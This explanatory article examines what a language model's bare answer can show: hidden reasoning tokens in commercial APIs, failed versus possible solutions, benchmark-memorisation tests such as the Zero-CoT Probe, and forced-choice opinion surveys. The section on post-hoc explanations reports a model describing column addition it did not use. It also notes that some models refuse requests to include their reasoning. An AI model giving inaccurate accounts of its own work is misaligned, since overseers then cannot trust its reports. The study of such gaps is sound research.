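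StALT is also not very useful for bare answers. Furuya and Tanimura measured it while models wrote out long reasoning, and a bare answer has few tokens to compare. If the answer is a single token, such as "yes" or "B", T − 1 is zero and the score is undefined.

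## What may be inferred from a bare answer?

People often use bare answers as evidence about how a model works. They conclude that it didn't reason, can't solve a problem, or has seen the question before. They may also ask it to explain its answer afterwards, or treat its choice between two options as its opinion. A bare answer can't establish any of this alone, but a further observation often can.

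### "No reasoning is visible, so none was written"

This inference requires an interface that returns everything the model writes. Researchers who run an open model on their own hardware can read every token, but most commercial interfaces leave out some of the text.

In a sample response from Anthropic, the visible text "The answer is 12,231" follows a thinking block with an empty text field and a signature, which is an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. When Claude skips thinking on a simple request, the response has no thinking block. Only someone who inspects the whole response can therefore tell the two cases apart. An empty thinking block is less clear evidence of reasoning when the model uses tools, because some Claude models also put progress notes for the user in thinking blocks, and those can come back empty too.

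A reader who knows the effort setting still can't be sure whether Claude reasoned before giving a bare answer. According to Anthropic, Claude almost always thinks at the default level, "high", and skips thinking for simple tasks at "low". Whether it thinks varies from request to request, so hidden reasoning may precede only some of the bare answers in a conversation.

The wording of the request can also affect how much a model reasons. Anthropic says the sentence "Answer directly without deliberating" suppresses thinking for one turn, and warns that the effect of such guidance can depend on its exact wording. An instruction meant only to shorten the visible response might therefore also reduce the hidden reasoning, and the user couldn't tell from the answer whether it had.

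Google's models raise similar problems. According to Google's documentation page *Gemini thinking*, every thought step carries an encrypted signature, but its summary may be empty. The signature is present even after minimal reasoning, so it doesn't show how much the model wrote. The length of the summary doesn't either, since Google's thinking limits apply to the raw thoughts and not to the summaries. Even the "minimal" setting, which Google Cloud describes as close as possible to no thinking, doesn't guarantee that the model did none.

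A developer who switches models can also start receiving reasoned answers without changing the request. AWS's *Adaptive thinking*, a page for customers of Amazon's cloud service, warns that a request that doesn't mention thinking runs without it on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and with it on Claude Sonnet 5. Someone who compared the two models' bare answers and found the newer one better at arithmetic might attribute the improvement to silent computation, when the newer model had written out the sums in its thinking.

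Intermediary services can also hide a model's reasoning. Vercel, which passes developers' requests on to many companies' models, offers a setting that leaves reasoning on but removes it from the response.

Token counts are usually the best evidence of hidden reasoning available to a customer. *Reasoning tokens*, from OpenRouter, another intermediary, describes a response with 302 output tokens, of which 301 were reasoning and only one was visible. OpenAI also reports the number of reasoning tokens in each response, which it says can range from a few hundred to tens of thousands.

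A count above zero shows that the model wrote hidden text, but not that it used the text to work out the answer. OpenAI's documentation includes a summary of a model's reasoning about the capital of France. In it, the model calls the answer a well-known fact, then considers whether to include a hint of the city's charm. The second part is about style, and the model would presumably have answered "Paris" without it.

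A reported count of zero reasoning tokens can be wrong. A user's post on Google's developer forum, *Why are reasoning_tokens for openai/gpt-oss-120b-maas always returned as 0?*, includes a response with a reasoning token count of zero, even though its reasoning field reads "We need to answer reflectively."

A safer check is to compare the total number of output tokens with the length of the visible answer. The total includes some formatting tokens that users can't see, so a surplus of three or four means little. But if a model returns "12,231" and the provider bills for 400 output tokens, the model almost certainly wrote something else. If the total is about what the visible answer needs, and the provider counts accurately, it's reasonable to conclude that the model wrote no hidden reasoning, though the network may still have carried out several steps without writing them out.

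### "The answer is wrong, so the model can't solve the problem"

A wrong bare answer shows only that the model failed on this attempt, in this format and without written steps. Concluding that the model cannot solve the problem assumes that it had no better method available.

Lan, Cao and colleagues (2026) provide a clear counterexample in *The Illusion of Reasoning*. They tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a model specialised in mathematics, on new versions of GSM8K's grade-school problems. It got 33.2% right when they forced it to answer immediately and 96.2% when it could write out its reasoning.

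The model got 66.8% of these problems wrong when it gave bare answers, but only 3.8% wrong when it reasoned. It could therefore solve at least 94% of the problems it got wrong at first (63 of the 66.8 percentage points), though someone who saw only the bare answers might have concluded that all of them were beyond it.

The format of a question can affect accuracy even when the model shows its working. Lei and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B the same numerical questions with and without answer options, with thinking off. It got 77.8% right with the options and 52.6% without them, although it wrote explicit inference in about nine out of ten responses to each version. Options can reveal an error when the model's result matches none of them. They also make a lucky guess more likely. Without options, a grading program may reject a correct answer because of its notation.

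An evaluator should therefore check that the program read the answer correctly, then let the model reason about the same question several times. If the model sometimes succeeds, it can solve the problem, though perhaps not reliably. If it always fails, that is stronger evidence that it can't solve the problem, but not proof, since a longer token limit or a different prompt might help.

One failed attempt is also not enough to support the narrower claim that a model can't solve a problem without written steps. An evaluator should at least try repeating the prompt, which sometimes improves bare answers, and rewording it a few times.

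A bare-answer score can still be useful. If a company builds a product that accepts only immediate answers from a model with thinking off, the 33.2% is the relevant figure, even if the model could do better by writing out its working.

### "The answer is right at once, so it was memorised"

A model that immediately gives the right answer to a multi-step problem may have learned the answer in training, or it may have worked it out silently, as models sometimes can. The right answer alone therefore doesn't show that the model learned it in training. That possibility is still a serious concern for anyone who uses public benchmarks, because developers may train on the questions by accident or to improve their scores.

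Bayes' rule shows how much this assumption matters. Suppose that a model has memorised 20% of the questions on a test and immediately gets 95% of those right. Let q be the share of the other questions that it also gets right immediately. Then the chance that any one right answer is memorised is:

P(memorised | right) = (0.20 × 0.95) / (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × q)

| Unmemorised questions answered correctly (q) | Calculation | Chance that a right answer is memorised |
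|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.19 / 0.23 | 83% |
| 30% | 0.19 / 0.43 | 44% |
| 54% | 0.19 / 0.62 | 31% |

A right answer from the weak model in the first row is good evidence of memorisation. In the second row, it's slightly more likely that the model worked out the answer than recalled it. The figures in these two rows are invented, but the 54% in the third is close to the 53.7% that GPT-5.1 got right when it answered Lan and colleagues' new versions of GSM8K problems immediately. For a model that good, a right answer raises the chance of memorisation only from 20% to 31%.

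#### How the Zero-CoT Probe works

Lan and colleagues developed a test, the Zero-CoT Probe, that estimates q instead of assuming it. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought.) They call a model's ability to answer complex questions without written steps its "superpower", and they measure it with questions the model is unlikely to have seen. The test has four steps:

1. A language model rewrites each benchmark question with new names, a new setting and new numbers of similar size, keeping the logic the same. Two other models check the solution, and both must accept it.
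2. The researchers make the model under test answer the original and the rewritten questions immediately. They prefill the start of an answer box for open models and use a strict answer-only instruction for the GPT models.
3. They compare its performance on the two sets.
4. They convert the difference into a score for how strongly it suggests memorisation.

For example, one original question describes a 12-inch stack of six books, with 80 pages to the inch, and asks for the average number of pages per book, which is 160. The rewritten version describes a 15-inch stack of five notebooks, with 90 pages to the inch, so the answer is 270. A model that works out the answer silently should do about equally well on both versions, while one that has learned to associate the first question with "160" should do worse on the second.

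The comparison is fair only if the rewritten questions are as difficult as the originals. Five students checked 100 rewritten questions from GSM8K and 100 from MATH. They judged 93 of the GSM8K questions and 94 of the MATH questions equally difficult, and found one error in each set.

#### What the probe found

The researchers first tested two models whose developers had disclosed training them on parts of GSM8K and MATH. They also used GSM1K, a set of grade-school problems published after both models' training data ended. The table shows how many problems the models got right without reasoning.

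| Model and problems | In the training data? | Original version | Rewritten version |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math, GSM8K | Yes | 29.7% | 21.7% |
| DeepSeek-Math, MATH | Yes | 37.3% | 20.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, MATH | Yes | 49.3% | 31.3% |
| DeepSeek-Math, GSM1K | No | 16.0% | 18.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, GSM1K | No | 23.3% | 22.2% |

Both models did much better on the original versions of problems than on the rewritten versions when the problems came from their training data, but not when they were new problems from GSM1K. Rewriting could accidentally make the arithmetic harder, because people who write problems often choose numbers that work out neatly, and a language model that replaces them might not. If that explained the gaps, the models should also have done noticeably worse on the rewritten GSM1K problems.

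Much of the advantage remained when the researchers changed the wording but kept the original numbers. Qwen2.5-Math got 43.1% of the paraphrased MATH questions right, so it had learned something more general than the exact wording. A search for exact copies of the questions could miss this.

When Qwen2.5-Math could write out its reasoning, it scored about the same on the original GSM8K problems (95.8%) as on the rewritten ones (96.2%), which hid the difference seen in its bare answers. Evaluators who allow reasoning could therefore miss memorisation that bare answers reveal.

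The researchers also created memorisation deliberately. They trained Qwen2.5-Math on six paraphrases of each question from half of Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems. In a sample of 1,000 questions from the half used for training, the model got 26.7% right in the original wording and 16.7% right in the rewritten versions. The probe found little evidence of memorisation in the half left out of training.

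A developer who expected this test might also train on questions with changed numbers. Lan and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-8B, using three paraphrased and three renumbered versions of each question. The model still did better on the originals (39.2% correct against 28.6%), presumably because its training hadn't included the particular numbers in the test.

#### Reading the confidence score

The probe's final score, called contamination confidence, starts from a p-value. This is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the model had no advantage on the original questions. For p below about 0.37, the researchers calculate:

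B = 1 / (−e · p · ln p)

confidence = B / (B + 1)

B is the largest factor by which the result could favour memorisation over no memorisation. A p-value of 0.05 gives B = 2.5 and a confidence of 0.71, and a p-value of 0.01 gives B = 8.0 and a confidence of 0.89. For larger p-values, B is 1 and the confidence is 0.5.

The confidence score is an upper limit on the probability that the model memorised the benchmark, assuming a 50% chance before the test. A score of 0.5 therefore means that the test found no evidence of memorisation, not that there's an even chance of it. The score also doesn't measure how much the model memorised. In the Omni-MATH experiment, the gap in accuracy was about 10 points with samples of both 50 and 1,000 questions, but the confidence was 0.58 with the smaller sample and 1.00 with the larger.

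#### Why silent computation weakens the inference

The probe gives evidence about a set of questions. Its results for commercial models show why that evidence doesn't apply to any single answer.

| Model and problems | Original version | Rewritten version | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GSM8K | 55.7% | 53.0% | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o, MATH500 | 38.0% | 32.9% | 0.98 |
| GPT-5.1, GSM8K | 54.9% | 53.7% | 0.55 |
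| GPT-5.1, MATH500 | 39.6% | 37.6% | 0.55 |

With few exceptions, the models gave bare answers. Both answered all the GSM8K problems and at least 92.8% of the MATH500 problems without visible reasoning. The interface reported zero reasoning tokens for every response to the forced prompt.

Lan and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o's training data included material from both benchmarks, but make no claim about GPT-5.1's. Even if they are right, memorisation explains little of GPT-4o's score on GSM8K. The model got about 56% of the original problems right and 53% of the rewritten ones, so its advantage on the originals accounts for only about 5% of its right answers there. For DeepSeek-Math on MATH, the same calculation gives 45%.

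These percentages count only the answers that the model apparently wouldn't have got right without memorising them. It may also have memorised answers that it could have computed. So the method can establish how much memory improved the score, but not how many right answers came from memory.

Remembering and computing also can't be sharply separated. A model might have learned a fixed routine for problems about stacks of books and apply it to any numbers. The probe would count this as ability, since the model would do equally well on both versions. Lan and colleagues defend that choice, arguing that a model that handles new numbers has learned the underlying problem.

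#### Checking a single answer

For a single question, the obvious check is to change the numbers and ask again. Suppose that a model has given a right answer and that the chance of memorisation is 44%, as in the second row of the Bayes table. It then gets the rewritten version wrong. If it had memorised the first answer, it might fail on the new version 70% of the time. If it had worked out the first answer silently, it can probably solve similar problems, so it might fail only 20% of the time. These figures are also invented. The chance of memorisation becomes:

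(0.19 × 0.70) / (0.19 × 0.70 + 0.24 × 0.20) = 0.133 / 0.181 = 73%

Several rewritten versions would be more informative than one, because a single failure could be a slip in arithmetic.

Another check is whether the model can reproduce the question. Lan and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math the first 40% of MATH questions and collected 16 continuations of each. They scored the closest continuation by its overlap with the real ending, with 1 a perfect match. Scores averaged 0.62 for the original wording and 0.27 for paraphrases. A model that completes an unusual question word for word has almost certainly seen it. But a model that can't do this may still have learned the question from a paraphrase.

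Changing the numbers works only for questions that contain numbers. The approach could extend to other questions if someone wrote new versions that were equally hard and had different answers. For a question such as "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?", the distinction between knowing the answer and having memorised it hardly matters, because they are the same thing.

### "The model can tell us afterwards how it got there"

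A user who receives a bare answer can ask how the model reached it. The reply is informative about that process only if the model has access to a record of it and bases its explanation on that record.

Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of 36 + 59 failed this test. When asked how it got 95, the model wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. But the network had used the two parallel paths that Lindsey and colleagues traced.

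Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. It learned to explain addition by imitating the human explanations in its training data, which typically describe the column method. It learned to add because training adjusted its weights until its answers were right, and nothing in that process required its method to match the explanation. The model could therefore give an inaccurate account without trying to deceive anyone.

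This example shows that a fluent and mathematically correct explanation can misdescribe how the model reached its answer. It can't show how often explanations are wrong, because it is one small calculation by a model from 2024.

A model could in principle draw on its earlier calculation when it explains an answer, because its attention heads can still read activations from earlier in the conversation, and these may retain traces of the calculation. But asking a question can make the network compute something new, which may be why line lengths appeared in Anthropic's lens only when the researchers asked about them.

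#### When the earlier reasoning is missing

A model may not be able to read its hidden reasoning when the user later asks for an explanation, even though it wrote the steps down. On older Claude models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic removes the thinking from earlier turns once the user sends a new message. OpenAI's models from before GPT-5.6 also leave out earlier reasoning by default. If a user asks one of these models how it got 12,231, it has to construct an explanation from the question and the answer, without its original working.

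Newer models from both companies keep earlier reasoning by default, which removes this obstacle as long as the user stays with the same model, but switching models can bring it back. For instance, Claude Opus 5.5 can't read reasoning from Claude Fable 5.1, so if a user switches from Fable to Opus and asks about an earlier answer, Opus has to explain another model's answer without the reasoning behind it. OpenAI also drops reasoning when a conversation moves to a different family of models.

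Asking Claude Opus 5.5 and several other recent models to include their internal reasoning in the response can also lead to a refusal. Anthropic advises developers to read the thinking blocks instead, but those don't show the full reasoning.

Even a complete record of the written steps may not show what determined the answer, as with the moral judgements that Qwen3-1.7B gave after a hint in Du and colleagues' experiment.

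#### Testing an explanation

Researchers can test an explanation by changing the step it describes. Lindsey and colleagues did this for a silent step by replacing Texas with California. When an open model writes out its reasoning, researchers can edit a step and let the model continue. If the answer stays the same whatever the step contains, the step probably wasn't important.

Users of commercial models can't make these changes, but they can compare a model's explanation with its mistakes. Someone who adds in columns and forgets to carry will often be wrong by exactly 10 or 100. If a model's explanation describes carrying digits, but its answers are about the right size with the wrong last digit, the explanation is doubtful. Errors that fit the explanation would be weaker evidence in its favour, since other methods might produce the same errors.

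An explanation can be useful even if it doesn't accurately describe how the model reached its answer. The column method proves that 36 + 59 is 95, whether or not the model used it, so a user can check the explanation as a separate argument that the answer is right. The explanation needs independent support only when it is used as evidence of how the model produced the answer.

### "A forced choice reports the model's opinion or preference"

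Researchers often study models' values by giving the models multiple-choice survey questions and asking for only a letter. Treating that letter as an opinion assumes that the model has a reasonably stable tendency on the subject, that one of the options matches it, and that the format doesn't change it.

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, tested these assumptions with the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire that asks people how strongly they agree or disagree with political statements and has no neutral option. Models gave substantially different answers when they weren't forced to choose. Their answers also depended on how the prompt forced a choice and on small changes in the wording of the statements, and they changed again when the researchers asked for open-ended responses.

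#### The first letter and the full response

Some researchers compare the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the model's first token and count the most probable letter as its choice, without having the model write a response. This takes little compute and gives a precise number, but the letter may not match the answer the model would write.

For example, a model asked whether the state should own the railways might nearly always write a balanced discussion without choosing. The first-letter method would still record a "yes" if A (yes) were slightly more probable than B (no) as the first token.

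Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) found in *"My Answer is C"* that, for some instruction-tuned models, the most probable first letter differed from the choice in the written response more than 60% of the time. The mismatch was especially common in models trained heavily on conversation or safety. Stricter prompts, including ones that told the model to start with a letter, didn't eliminate it.

Reading the model's one-letter response avoids this mismatch, but the letter may still differ from what the model would choose after reasoning, as GPT-4's ratings of human–robot interactions did. If a model's choice changes when it reasons, there may be no good reason to call either choice its real opinion. The immediate choice is better evidence of how the model would answer in a product that asks for labels, and the reasoned choice is better evidence of how it would answer in a chatbot that discusses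 the subject.

#### Biases that have nothing to do with opinions

The answer format can push a model towards one option. Lei and colleagues could detect Qwen3-4B's shift towards "no" under the strict instruction because they asked factual questions and knew the right answers. In an opinion survey, which has no right answers, the same tendency would look like disagreement with the statements.

The way researchers collect answers can also exaggerate a slight preference. Suppose a model gives "agree" a probability of 52% and "disagree" 48%. At temperature zero, a researcher who asks the question 100 times will get "agree" every time, which looks like a firm conviction. Recording the probabilities, or sampling repeatedly at a higher temperature, would show that the split is nearly even.

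#### The case for forced choices

Forced choices let researchers compare many models with one another and with people who took the same survey. With free text, a person or model has to decide whether three balanced paragraphs amount to agreement, and may introduce another bias.

Free responses may also conceal a tendency that matters. Developers often train chatbots to avoid taking sides, so a model may write an even-handed discussion and still consistently favour one side when it has to choose. A model used to rank job applicants or select news stories does have to choose. A forced choice between similar applicants is therefore closer to how the model would be used in hiring than an essay on fairness is.

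There is evidence that the choices aren't arbitrary. Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, compared answers across rewordings, translations, related questions, and multiple-choice and open-ended formats. They found large models relatively consistent, though less so on controversial subjects such as euthanasia. Röttger and colleagues found less consistency, perhaps partly because the Political Compass Test they used consists largely of contested statements.

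In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues studied models' preferences by forcing them to choose between pairs of outcomes. They checked whether the choices fitted a single ranking. For example, a model that chose A over B and B over C should also choose A over C. Larger models' choices were more coherent in this sense, which would be hard to explain if the models were choosing at random.

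However, consistent answers aren't enough to show that a model has an opinion. A model that always picks the first option will give the same answer every time if the order of the options never changes. Even a coherent ranking of outcomes might hold only when the model has to choose between two of them in a single token.

Researchers can rule out the simpler explanations by changing the order of the options, reversing the statements so that "agree" becomes "disagree", and adding an option for no opinion. They can then compare the one-letter answer with a free response and with a choice made after reasoning. If the same position appears in all of these, they can reasonably describe it as a stable tendency of the model. If it appears only in the one-letter answers, they can say only that the model selects that option when the format requires a choice. Whether even a stable tendency counts as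 an opinion is a philosophical question that more surveys can't settle.
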